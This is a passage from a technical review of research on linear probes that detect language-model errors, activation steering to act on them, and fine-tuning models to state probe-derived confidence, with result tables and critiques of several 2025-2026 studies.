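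| Model variant | Probe, planted error (AUROC) | Same probe, failure (AUROC) | Best output measure, planted error (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.993 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.990 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3 4B, extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

Detection still worked when the researchers kept all versions of a problem out of the training data, and it scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from the probe's training data. But much of this detection may need no computation by the model. At layer 0, before the first layer has acted, each activation vector depends only on its own token, so the average over a prompt is effectively a count of the words and digits in it. A probe on that average scored about 0.91 for Qwen2.5 3B. Goel and colleagues point out that a layer-0 probe on the last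 token scored exactly 0.500, but that would happen if every prompt ended in the same token.

The detection probe predicts failure at near chance because the failure test compares corrupted traces with one another, and the probe has learned nothing that would rank them. Even a perfect detector would give them all high scores. Whether the final answer is wrong depends on what the model does next, such as whether it recalculates the earlier value or relies on it. Goel and colleagues used the detection probe for both tests and did not train a second one on failures, so the activations may still contain information about which errors will lead to a wrong answer.

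The definition of failure is also narrow. A trace counted as a failure only if the model solved the clean version of the problem and missed the corrupted one. Problems it missed both times counted as non-failures. These made up most of the comparison group, because the models solved fewer than a third of the clean problems. An AUROC near 0.5 therefore means the probe couldn't pick out the cases where the planted error changed the outcome, which is harder than predicting a wrong answer.

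Stated confidence was no better. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave a very high or very low one, and their high-scored answers were wrong about as often as their low-scored ones. Extended reasoning left the probe's AUROC unchanged but cut Qwen3 4B's accuracy on corrupted traces from 27.9% to 1.2%. Accuracy on clean problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%, so extended reasoning disrupted the model's answers in general.

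Goel and colleagues then used the probe to trigger three remedies. Reprompting added an instruction to recheck. Replacing the prior step had the model write its previous reply again and continue from there. Branch-and-pick sampled four continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe. The table shows how many answers were rescued (changed from wrong to right) or broken (changed from right to wrong), out of 65 traces for Qwen2.5 3B.

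| Remedy | Rescued | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the prior step | 21 | 16 | +5 |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 | +3 |

Of the three methods, only reprompting relied on the model to act on a warning, and it changed no outcomes. In the other two, an outside program either reopened a step or chose the continuation. Both net gains could be due to chance. If rescues and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 21 rescues to 16 breaks would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur more than a third of the time. Branch-and-pick also rescued four answers and broke none in Llama 3.1 8B, using roughly ten times as much computation.

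Replacing the prior step removed much of what the probe was detecting. The probe flagged 96% to 100% of the corrupted traces before the replacement and 32% to 39% after it. Accuracy did not rise to match, but it had little room to rise, because the planted errors had lowered the accuracy of the models without extended reasoning by only a few points.

### Measuring the gap by what it costs

Counting rescued and broken answers measures how useful a signal is, but does not establish what the model knows. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, use the same idea to answer an objection about steering. Pushing activations along a probe's direction often has little effect on behaviour. The model may make poor use of the information, or it may use a different representation that the probe missed. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear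 Steering* (2026) shows that the second explanation is possible. In a medical task with three kinds of failure, two methods found different directions that classified the failures about equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, so accuracy alone could not identify which direction to push.

Sobotka and colleagues had language models play a repeated game in which two players each choose action A or B. The prompt gave the payoffs and all past moves, and the opponent chose at random with fixed probabilities. A linear probe estimated those probabilities from the model's activations just before it chose. The researchers then calculated the best action given the probe's estimate:

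a* = argmaxₐ Σ b(a′) u(a, a′)

Here b(a′) is the estimated probability that the opponent plays a′, and u(a, a′) is the model's payoff for playing a against it. Suppose playing A earns 10 points if the opponent plays A and none if the opponent plays B, while playing B always earns 4. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, playing A earns 7 points on average. A model that chose A only half the time would average 5.5, so it would lose 1.5 points a round by failing to use an accurate estimate.

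In 1,000 games for each of three open models, playing the best action under the probe's estimate would have done better than the model's own play about 95% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B closed 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, and following the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of what remained. The calculation doesn't change the model's activations, so it holds whether or not the model uses the probe's direction. Sobotka and colleagues count relying on another, less accurate representation as one way a model can fail to use the information it has.

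This is a good answer to the objection about steering, but it doesn't show that the missing points come from an unused belief. The 95% figure compares a fixed choice with the model's full set of probabilities, so the model falls short whenever it is less than certain of the better action. The models still did worse, though, when the researchers counted only their most probable action. The payoffs were also independent random numbers, and in half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that misses that action has misread the payoffs, and no belief about the opponent would help. The models also favoured the letter A, even after the researchers swapped the labels.

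The payoff test does not need a probe. Sobotka and colleagues got the same result when they used the models' own stated estimates of the opponent's probabilities, which is better evidence of a failure to act because the model had already put the information into words. A linear predictor given only the payoffs and past moves also estimated these probabilities nearly as well as the probe did, since counting the moves is enough. The activations did contain more information than this about other quantities, such as the game's equilibrium strategies, where the simple predictor was no better than chance, but the payoff test used the opponent's probabilities.

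Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt changed the models' choices a lot but did not reliably raise their payoffs. The gap is smaller in GPT-5.4 mini, a newer commercial model from OpenAI. Following its own stated estimates would have earned it more in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

### Checks before training on a probe

If a probe mostly detects short answers or chemistry questions, training on its score will teach the model to track those features instead of its own errors. Most checks for this take much less compute than a training run.

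The labels should mark the model's own errors, in the kind of text it will write in use. Servedio et al. (2025) argue that earlier work on truthfulness often used synthetic data too unrealistic for the results to carry over to model-generated text. Planted errors have the same weakness. If a program assigns the labels, someone should check a sample by hand, because a probe can learn the program's mistakes.

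The probe then needs to be compared with strong baselines: features of the question and the answer, a classifier trained on the text, the model's output margin with a fitted threshold, and another model's activations. Deciding in advance how large the probe's advantage must be, as Subhnil and colleagues did, keeps researchers from calling a gain of 0.03 a discovery after they see the results. Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of its difficulty.

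The label also has to suit the action being trained. Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong answers by having the model continue from various points in its reasoning. Some problems were beyond the model from the start, another attempt could have fixed some errors, and others came from a single step that ruined a promising attempt. At a cutoff of 0.5, their correctness probe for the 8B model missed 47% of the errors that another attempt could have fixed and 81% of those caused by a single step. None of their individual probes located that step better than a rule based only on the length of the reasoning. Training a model on such a score would do little to help it decide where to revise.

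Researchers can also take a probe's labels from the results of an intervention. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from a run where the model wrote out its reasoning into one where it answered directly, and recorded whether the right answer appeared. The right answer appeared for 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the probe learned to predict which ones would work. A project that trains a model to use its error signal doesn't need the model to use it already, but the information does need to be present by the time the model has to act.

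The last check is to use the probe's output to decide the answer, then compare the results with those from random interventions and from a threshold on the output probabilities. For the 4B model in the YES-or-NO task, using the probe's output would fix 52 errors. The overall accuracies imply that it would also make about 30 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 22 correct answers out of 1,200.

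## How far can the signal be used without training the model?

The simplest way to use an error signal is to act on it while the model runs, without changing the weights. A program can use the probe's output to choose the answer, or push the model's activations towards the state that accompanies right answers and let the model write the rest. Training takes more work, so it is worth doing only if it beats these methods or matches them without needing a probe at run time.

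### How steering works

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation vector, v is the direction of the push and α is its strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. To build v, researchers usually run the model on examples that show some property and on others that don't, average the activations in each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If the averages were (2, 5, 1) for confident answers and (1, 5, 3) for doubtful ones, v would be (1, 0, −2). Adding 0.5v to the doubtful average gives (1.5, 5, 2), which is halfway to the confident average.

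The two groups should differ only in the property of interest, so Kumaran and colleagues also balanced the groups by which option the model had chosen. This was for their confidence vector in Gemma 3 27B. They scaled v to 3% of the activations' typical length and used strengths of up to 2.

A probe's weights, w, can also serve as v, but *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the best direction for detecting a property is usually not the best for changing it. Suppose one activation, x, contains a truth signal plus noise, and another, y, contains only the same noise. The best probe computes x − y, which cancels the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). But true and false statements differ on average only in x, so the difference between their averages points along (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's weights would also change y, which contains no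 truth signal.

In three models, pushing along the best probe direction for truthfulness shifted the preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as pushing along the difference between averages, when both pushes disturbed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a sharper contrast in Gemma 2 2B. Steering along one direction removed unwanted formatting marks from all of the model's replies, and none of 100 random directions did. The model's activations separated questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, from questions about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along the difference between the two groups' activations made the model invent more answers. A different direction, tilted towards words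 that begin a refusal, raised the refusal rate for questions about plausible-sounding inventions from 13% to 60%.

### Missed hazards in clinical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested steering in language models on 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged 144 of these to contain a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, missed 79, and raised 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless cases. Linear probes on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

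The researchers tried four ways of recovering the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and set the concepts most closely linked to hazards to chosen values. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero, and held the 20 features most closely linked to hazards at the levels typical of detected hazards. The other two subtracted the average activations for missed hazards from those for detected hazards and added the difference at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

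| Intervention | Strength | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, Steerling-8B | 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts, Steerling-8B | 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Autoencoder features | 1 or 2 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Difference vector, layer 22 | 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Difference vector, layer 23 | 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
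| Difference vector, layer 23 | 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, layer 23 | 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, layer 23 | 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling-8B rows cover only the cases written by a physician. The model's best hazard setting switched the hazard concepts off. If those concepts controlled the answer, switching them off should have made detection worse.

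The best result, at strength 10, corrected 19 misses and lost 4 detections, raising Qwen's total from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards (45% to 56%). If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand, but the researchers picked the best of five strengths. At strength 1, the vector did no better than a random direction. At strength 5, it gained a net 10 detections while the random direction lost 6, so the direction probably matters. Basu and colleagues ran no random control at strength 10 because they ran out of computing time.

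Even this gain is uncertain, for two reasons. The researchers built the vector from the same 144 cases they tested it on, so it may work less well on new ones. They also measured the effects of steering only on hazards. Because the vector points from missed hazards to detected ones, it may make the model raise more alarms whether or not a hazard is present. If it changed the verdict on harmless cases as often as on missed hazards (24%), it would add about 52 false alarms to the existing 40.

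### Why the 53-point gap is misleading

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the information in Qwen's internal states and its output. They calculate it by subtracting Qwen's detection rate, 45.1%, from the probe's AUROC, 98.2%. These numbers measure different things, since only AUROC accounts for false alarms. A model that flagged every case would have a detection rate of 100% but an AUROC of 50%.

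The probe classified 96% of cases correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen. The probe's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.65 for Qwen's verdicts.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the study's scoring program, which searched responses for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, so about 40 of its 79 misses were probably detections that were worded differently. Basu and colleagues point out that the same original program scored both steered and unsteered responses. Even so, some of the 19 corrections may only be changes of wording.

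The probe's score may also overstate how much it reveals about the model's knowledge. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases are real patient messages. A probe that detected only a case's source would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe at layer 0 already scored 0.964, which suggests that the words in the messages largely distinguish hazards from harmless cases.

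Still, a program that used the probe's output would have outperformed every steering method here. The probe made 15 errors in 400 cases, so it missed at most 15 hazards, compared with 64 for the best steered model. This outside-system case is a demanding baseline for any attempt to make the model itself use the signal.

### Changing answers without correcting them

Every missed hazard needs the same correction, which is to move the model towards raising an alarm. But the right answer usually differs from one question to the next, so a single vector can't contain the correction for every question. It can only help by strengthening or weakening a general tendency in the model.

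*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* tested this on medical exam questions, targeting errors that Llama 3.1 8B made on questions it usually got right. On a test of 1,273 questions, none of the 29 steering set-ups reliably improved accuracy, and one that pushed along a general direction from wrong to right answers lowered it by 12.1 points. Steering changed 38% to 56% of the model's answers in the conditions examined most closely, but it broke more answers than it fixed. The same code could steer whether the model refused requests, so a bug is unlikely to explain the failure.

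Adjusting the activations differently for each question worked somewhat better. The study trained a small non-linear network to make these adjustments while the language model's own weights stayed unchanged. The network corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 2.8 points.

Other results are mixed. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along their probes' directions at six strengths without correcting a single false answer. It steered at only one layer and one token, so stronger methods might do better. *Steering off Course* (2025) also found no improvement in many models, and harm in some. But *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports that steering along a learned correctness direction beat the next-best method by 17 points on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test. A multiple-choice prompt includes the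 right answer, so steering only has to shift the model's preference among the options. The medical exam was also multiple-choice, though, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, address the damage that a fixed push does to answers that were already right. Their probe predicts the size of the model's error as w·h, and they steer only when the prediction exceeds a threshold t:

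v = ((t − w·h) / ‖w‖²) w

This is the smallest push that brings the predicted error down to the threshold t. If t is 0.4, the push lowers a predicted error of 0.7 by 0.3, and a predicted error of 0.3 gets no push.

Lowering the probe's prediction doesn't guarantee a better answer. Hedström and colleagues therefore test several thresholds on separate questions and steer only if accuracy improves by more than a margin that allows for chance. With ten thresholds, 1,000 test questions and a 1% risk of error, their formula gives a margin of about 6.2 points. None of the steering gains in the medical exam study exceeds that margin.

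### Turning doubt into abstention

Steering is better suited to abstention because the desired change is the same for every doubtful question. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and sampled five more answers to each question. They called an error uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of the five samples, and confident if it repeated it in at least four. Both groups exclude questions where any sample was right. They then steered the models towards the activations typical of questions where no sample was right.

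| Change after steering, in percentage points | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became abstentions | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| The same, with a random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors that became abstentions | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Right answers that became abstentions | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering removed many errors with little downside, but mainly where repeated sampling already showed that the model was uncertain. It had little effect on errors that the models repeated consistently. It also corrected few of the errors where a right answer had appeared among the samples, fixing 11%, 3% and 3% in the three models, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for steering in a random direction. The groups contained only 33 to 71 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

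Sadeghi and Becker also tested steering only on questions that a probe flagged. In Llama, this reduced the loss of right answers from 7 points to 2 but kept only 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. Selecting questions by the model's token probabilities instead worked better in Llama but worse in some other comparisons, so the probe had no consistent advantage.

A strong effect on abstention doesn't mean that the model normally relies on the steered direction, and *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) treats these as separate claims. In one of its tests, steering raised abstention from 132 to 316 of 400 questions.

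### Making stated confidence match a probe

The clearest success changes only a model's stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that would be right. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes' weights had a cosine similarity below 0.04.

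A further test makes it less likely that this low figure is only noise in the probes. After Miao and Ungar removed ten accuracy-predicting directions from the activations, a probe for stated confidence still kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. A method can therefore change stated confidence along one direction while largely preserving the accuracy information in another.

The model rated its confidence on each question under 11 prompts, some urging caution and others not. The steering vector is the average activation for ratings above 75% minus the average for ratings below 25%, computed for each question and then averaged across questions. Because each comparison stays within one question, difficulty and topic cancel out.

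Their method then works in two stages:

1. The accuracy probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts the chance of a right answer. This becomes the target confidence.
2. A curve fitted in advance converts the target into a steering strength, and the model states its confidence under that push.

For example, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% on mathematics problems without steering, 29% at a steering strength of −0.5 and 71% at +0.5. If the probe predicted a 29% chance of success, the method would choose a strength near −0.5.

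| Model | Calibration error before steering | After steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9% | 3.7% | 4.0-fold |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1% | 3.3% | 10.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 10.7% | 3.4-fold |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but their figures show a range of 3.4 to 10.6 times. This large gain comes from the probe. The model only converts the probe's estimate into a stated percentage, which a program could print directly. The paper does not compare steering with this option, so it is unclear whether steering adds anything except a more natural way to present the number.

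The method also predicts how likely the model is to answer a question correctly, rather than checking a particular answer. The model states its confidence in response to a separate prompt that tells it not to solve the problem. If it solves a problem in 60% of attempts, the ideal confidence is 60% for every attempt, right or wrong.

The separate prompt is necessary because steering confidence while the model solved the problem reduced its accuracy. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63.

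### Changing confidence after the answer

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by intervening after the model has written its answer. The models solved mathematics problems and then wrote "yes" or "no" in a field to state whether they were confident. Qwen3 4B wrote "yes" on 97.5% of problems, including most of those it got wrong.

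A probe reads the activations at the fixed text between the answer and this field, and estimates the probability p that a confident answer is wrong. If p is at least 0.5, the method rescales the output z of certain attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens:

z′ = (1 + (g − 1)p) z

Each head has its own coefficient g, learned in advance while the model's weights stay fixed. The method leaves a head's output unchanged when p is below 0.5. With g = 0.2 and p = 0.9, it multiplies the output by 0.28.

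| Model and place of intervention | Wrong answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Right answers changed from "yes" to "no" | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, none | – | – | 21.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, last token before the field's value | 82.2% | 10.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, five earlier tokens | 63.3% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, none | – | – | 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B, last token before the field's value | 52.5% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
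| Gemma 3 4B, five earlier tokens | 9.5% | 0.7% | 23.6% |

The paper's abstract mentions the 82.2% and the 5.1% together, but the first is for Qwen's last token and the second is for the earlier tokens. Suppose a model marks 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones "yes". At the last token's rates, the method would change about 206 wrong answers and 81 right ones to "no". At the earlier tokens' rates, it would change about 158 wrong answers and 38 right ones.

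This method does use information about individual answers. In Qwen, the AUROC of stated confidence for correctness rose from 0.665 to as much as 0.911, which a uniform drop in confidence could not achieve. Ordinary steering changed at most 0.5% of the wrong answers marked "yes", but Li and colleagues tried only a limited range of strengths, so the push may have been too weak. Like Miao and Ungar's method, this one was not compared with a program that writes "no" whenever the probe's estimate passes a threshold. The answers stay the same, so accuracy does not improve.

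So stated confidence appears easier to improve than answers. Adjusting a confidence rating only requires changing it by an amount the probe supplies, while correcting an answer requires information the probe may not have. Better ratings don't remove the wrong answers, but they give users a better idea of which answers to check.

### What the methods cost to run

Adding a vector to the activations takes almost no computing time. Most of the work is finding a direction, layer and strength for each model beforehand. Vectors don't transfer fully between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, a truthfulness or sentiment vector taken from another model had 44% to 93% of the effect of the model's own vector. Steering also requires access to the activations, which companies that offer models only through an online service usually don't provide.

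Some methods add much more computation. Miao and Ungar tested 41 steering strengths to fit their curve, and for each new question they averaged 50 confidence ratings from a separate prompt. Li and colleagues' method needs no extra response, but it depends on a fixed output format and a probe that runs every time.

Sampling more answers might be a better use of the same computing time. On the medical exam, taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points to 72.7%, more than any form of steering did, and required no access to activations. Using a probe to choose among ten answers gave 70.7%. With only three answers, the probe reached 70.6% and the majority vote 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. With a single answer per question, withholding the 40% of answers that the probe rated least likely to be correct raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

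A trained model therefore has to compete with a probe that flags or withholds answers, and with a majority vote that uses no probe. Its main advantage would be more efficient inference, since a model that had learned to state the probe's estimate could do so in a single response, without anyone reading its activations.

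## What happens when a model is fine-tuned to report what a probe reads?

Researchers distil a probe into a model by scoring the model's answers with the probe once, before deployment, and fine-tuning the model to write those scores.

### From probe score to training target

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, call their version of the method Probe-SD. It works as follows:

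1. The model answers each training question 20 times. Each response contains some reasoning, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. A linear probe, trained beforehand on answers marked right or wrong, reads the activations just before each answer. It estimates the probability p that the answer is right. (A probe for errors would give 1 − p.)
3. A program replaces the confidence the model wrote with 100p, rounded, both in the reasoning and at the end. A second language model discards responses whose wording clashes with the new number.
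4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the edited responses.
5. The trained model runs without the probe.

To train abstention instead, step 3 replaces every answer whose p falls below a threshold with "I don't know".

The fine-tuning step minimises

−Σ wₜ log P(yₜ | question, earlier tokens)

where yₜ is the token at position t in the edited response and P is the probability the model gives it. The weight wₜ is 1 for most tokens. For Qwen3 14B, Xi and colleagues set it to 3 on the final confidence score, because a long response contains only a few score tokens. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) goes further and counts only the confidence tokens, though its targets come from the share of sampled answers that are right.

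Suppose the probe scores the answers to three questions:

| Question | Answer | Probe's estimate | Target from the probe | Target from a right-or-wrong label | Abstention target, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0.9 | 90% | 100% | Keep the answer |
| B | Right | 0.3 | 30% | 100% | "I don't know" |
| C | Wrong | 0.3 | 30% | 0% | "I don't know" |

B may have been a lucky guess. If nothing inside the model distinguishes B from C, the model can memorise 100% for one and 0% for the other, but that won't help with new questions. Across many answers like these, of which 30% are right, the loss above would train the model to give "100%" a probability of 0.3 and "0%" a probability of 0.7. If it always wrote the more probable number, it would always report 0%, whereas the probe's target trains it to report 30%.

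A different loss can achieve this without a probe. If the model states a confidence c and is trained to minimize the squared error, its average loss on these answers, 30% of which are right, is 0.3(1 − c)² + 0.7c². This is lowest at c = 0.3. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains on right-or-wrong labels with a loss of this kind.

The graded target also trains the model to ignore information that separates B from C if the model has that information but the probe missed it. Under the abstention target, the model would also abstain when it could have answered correctly.

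### What the trained model learned

Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 8B on 10,000 responses to TriviaQA questions. They tested the models on new TriviaQA questions and on three other trivia sets that were not in the training data. The table shows the results for Qwen. "Base" is Qwen before its maker trained it to follow instructions, and "instruct" is Qwen after that training.

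| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, TriviaQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on share of right answers, from base | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| *ConfTuner*, from instruct | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe-SD, from instruct | 0.031 | 0.135 | 0.774 |
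| Probe-SD, from base | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| The probe itself | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

On TriviaQA, rescaling the original confidence scores made them as well calibrated as the probe's. Training helped on the other datasets, where the rescaled scores were far too high. There the trained model came close to the probe's ranking, but its calibration error was almost twice the probe's.

Only the stated number changed. Accuracy on the other sets rose from 25.8% to 27.9%, but the base model reached 28.1% when trained on responses with their original confidence scores, so the gain came from starting with the base model.

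The model learned mostly about questions rather than individual answers. Among several answers to the same question, the probe ranked right ones above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.65. When Xi and colleagues assigned every answer to a question the average probe score for that question, calibration error on the other sets fell further, from 0.113 to 0.099. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in mathematics. One of its training sets contained a right and a wrong answer to each question and gave both the same target. The targets therefore had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but the trained model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 on test problems, presumably because it reflected how hard each problem was.

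### Are probe scores better targets than correctness labels?

In the most direct comparison, Xi and colleagues replaced the probe score with the share of a question's 20 answers that were right and kept the rest of the training the same. The resulting model's calibration error on the other trivia sets was 0.227, twice that of the model trained on probe scores. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its error was 0.109, nearly five times the 0.023 of the model trained on probe scores and also higher than the original model's 0.085.

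This is surprising because the share of right answers is the more accurate label. With ten samples per TriviaQA training question, it typically differed from the model's true accuracy on that question by 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score.

To find out why the less accurate label worked better, Xi and colleagues trained models on two hybrid labels. The first ordered the responses as the probe did but took its values from the other label, the share of right answers. It gave a calibration error of 0.145 on the other sets. The reverse combination gave 0.233, so most of the benefit comes from the probe's ordering. About 92% of the difference in Brier score between the model trained on the first hybrid and the one trained on the share of right answers came from questions that the models almost never got right. On these questions, the average stated confidence was 18% for the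 first model and 29% for the second.

Xi and colleagues' explanation is that the probe can use only information in the activations, so the model can learn to reproduce its scores on new questions. The share of right answers also depends on things the activations don't reveal, which the model can only memorise. The models reproduced probe-ordered targets more closely on training questions, with a correlation of 0.90 to 0.92 against 0.86 to 0.87. They regard this result as consistent with their explanation but not proof of it.

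The comparison with *ConfTuner* is less favourable to the probe. Starting from the same instruct model, *ConfTuner* and Probe-SD were about equally well calibrated on the other trivia sets, but *ConfTuner* ranked answers better than both Probe-SD and the probe itself. However, *ConfTuner* was run only once, and its advantage over the probe came almost entirely from SimpleQA, where Qwen gets about 7% of questions right. It was also less consistent: when the model mentioned a confidence during its reasoning, its final number differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Probe-SD. Still, right-or-wrong labels with a suitable loss did roughly as well as a probe, which suggests that the graded target matters more than where it comes from.

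### Mistakes that carry over from the probe

One training response in Xi and colleagues' data names York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York a score of 0.665, so the edited response gives 66% confidence instead. That is an improvement, but training on this response still teaches the model to be fairly confident in a false answer.

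In the MMLU experiment, the researchers asked each question with its options in four different orders. Where the original model chose the same wrong option every time, its accuracy was 4%, but the probe's average estimate was 67%. The trained model repeated this overestimate, stating 69% confidence on questions of this kind. The training data contained the same overestimate, since the probe's average score was 0.71 on training questions that the model never got right. Training on the share of right answers hardly helped, as the stated confidence was still 65%, so the activations may contain little sign that these answers are wrong.

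Outside its training domain, a probe can still rank answers well even when its scores no longer match how often the answers are correct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the trivia probe ranked Qwen's answers with an AUROC of 0.864, but its calibration error was 0.398. It had been trained on questions that Qwen answered correctly 73% of the time, whereas Qwen solved 94% of the MATH-500 problems. Using the probe's scores as targets for mathematics would have trained the model to report too little confidence in many correct solutions.

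The model trained on trivia did not copy this error. Its confidence on MATH-500 had an AUROC of 0.872 and a calibration error of 0.053. Because 90% of the answers are right, a model that was highly confident in all of them would come close to that calibration error, but the AUROC is harder to achieve. An otherwise identical model trained with its original confidence scores reached an AUROC of 0.718. The probe's quality therefore limits what a model can learn directly from its scores, but the trained model may generalise differently from the probe.

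### Predicting a later probe from earlier activations

Probes usually work better after a model has answered than before, but waiting for the answer takes time. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (July 2026) tries to get some of the later probe's performance before the model answers by distilling one probe into another predictor. Kale does not fine-tune the language model.

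Kale first asks the model how likely it is to solve a problem, then has it answer, and then asks how likely the answer is to be right. A probe at the end of the last prompt learns from right-or-wrong labels and gives each answer a score t. A linear predictor then learns to estimate that score from the activations at the end of the first prompt, by minimising

Σ (ĉ − t)²

where ĉ is its estimate. At run time, the predictor needs only the question. Scoring a completed answer with the later probe costs 2.2 to 2.5 times as much.

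Kale tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on nine datasets, three each for factual recall, logic and mathematics. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Domain | Probe before the answer, trained on labels | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematics | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

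On factual recall, calibration error fell from 0.161 to 0.133, compared with 0.104 for the later probe. By these averages, the distilled predictor closed 58%, 72% and 53% of the AUROC gaps. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, possibly because the paper calculates the share for each model and then averages those shares.

The distilled predictor, trained on the later probe's graded scores, beat the one trained on plain correctness labels in all three domains. Both predictors used activations from before the answer, so the gain can't come from extra input. The graded scores are probably easier to learn from, much as a target of 30% is easier to learn than a mixture of 0% and 100%.

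Kale also reports that with only 25 training examples, the distilled predictor beat a probe trained on labels with the same number of examples. But the distilled predictor's targets came from a later probe trained on the full training set, so the predictor benefited indirectly from many more labels.

The predictor also worked on new datasets within the same domain, where it was generally better calibrated than the label-trained probe. With only 25 examples, it was slightly worse in a few models. Kale found no consistent advantage between domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics. Neither the model's answers nor its stated confidence changed in any of these tests, so a system using the predictor would still be acting on the signal from outside the model.

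### A pre-registered failure and its rescue

Repeated sampling can also supply the targets. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 4B, fixing the procedure and success criteria before collecting evaluation data. Each target was based on how many of ten samples were correct, from 5% confidence for none to 95% for all ten. The targets are therefore a form of correctness label, whereas self-consistency usually means agreement among samples, which needs no answer key.

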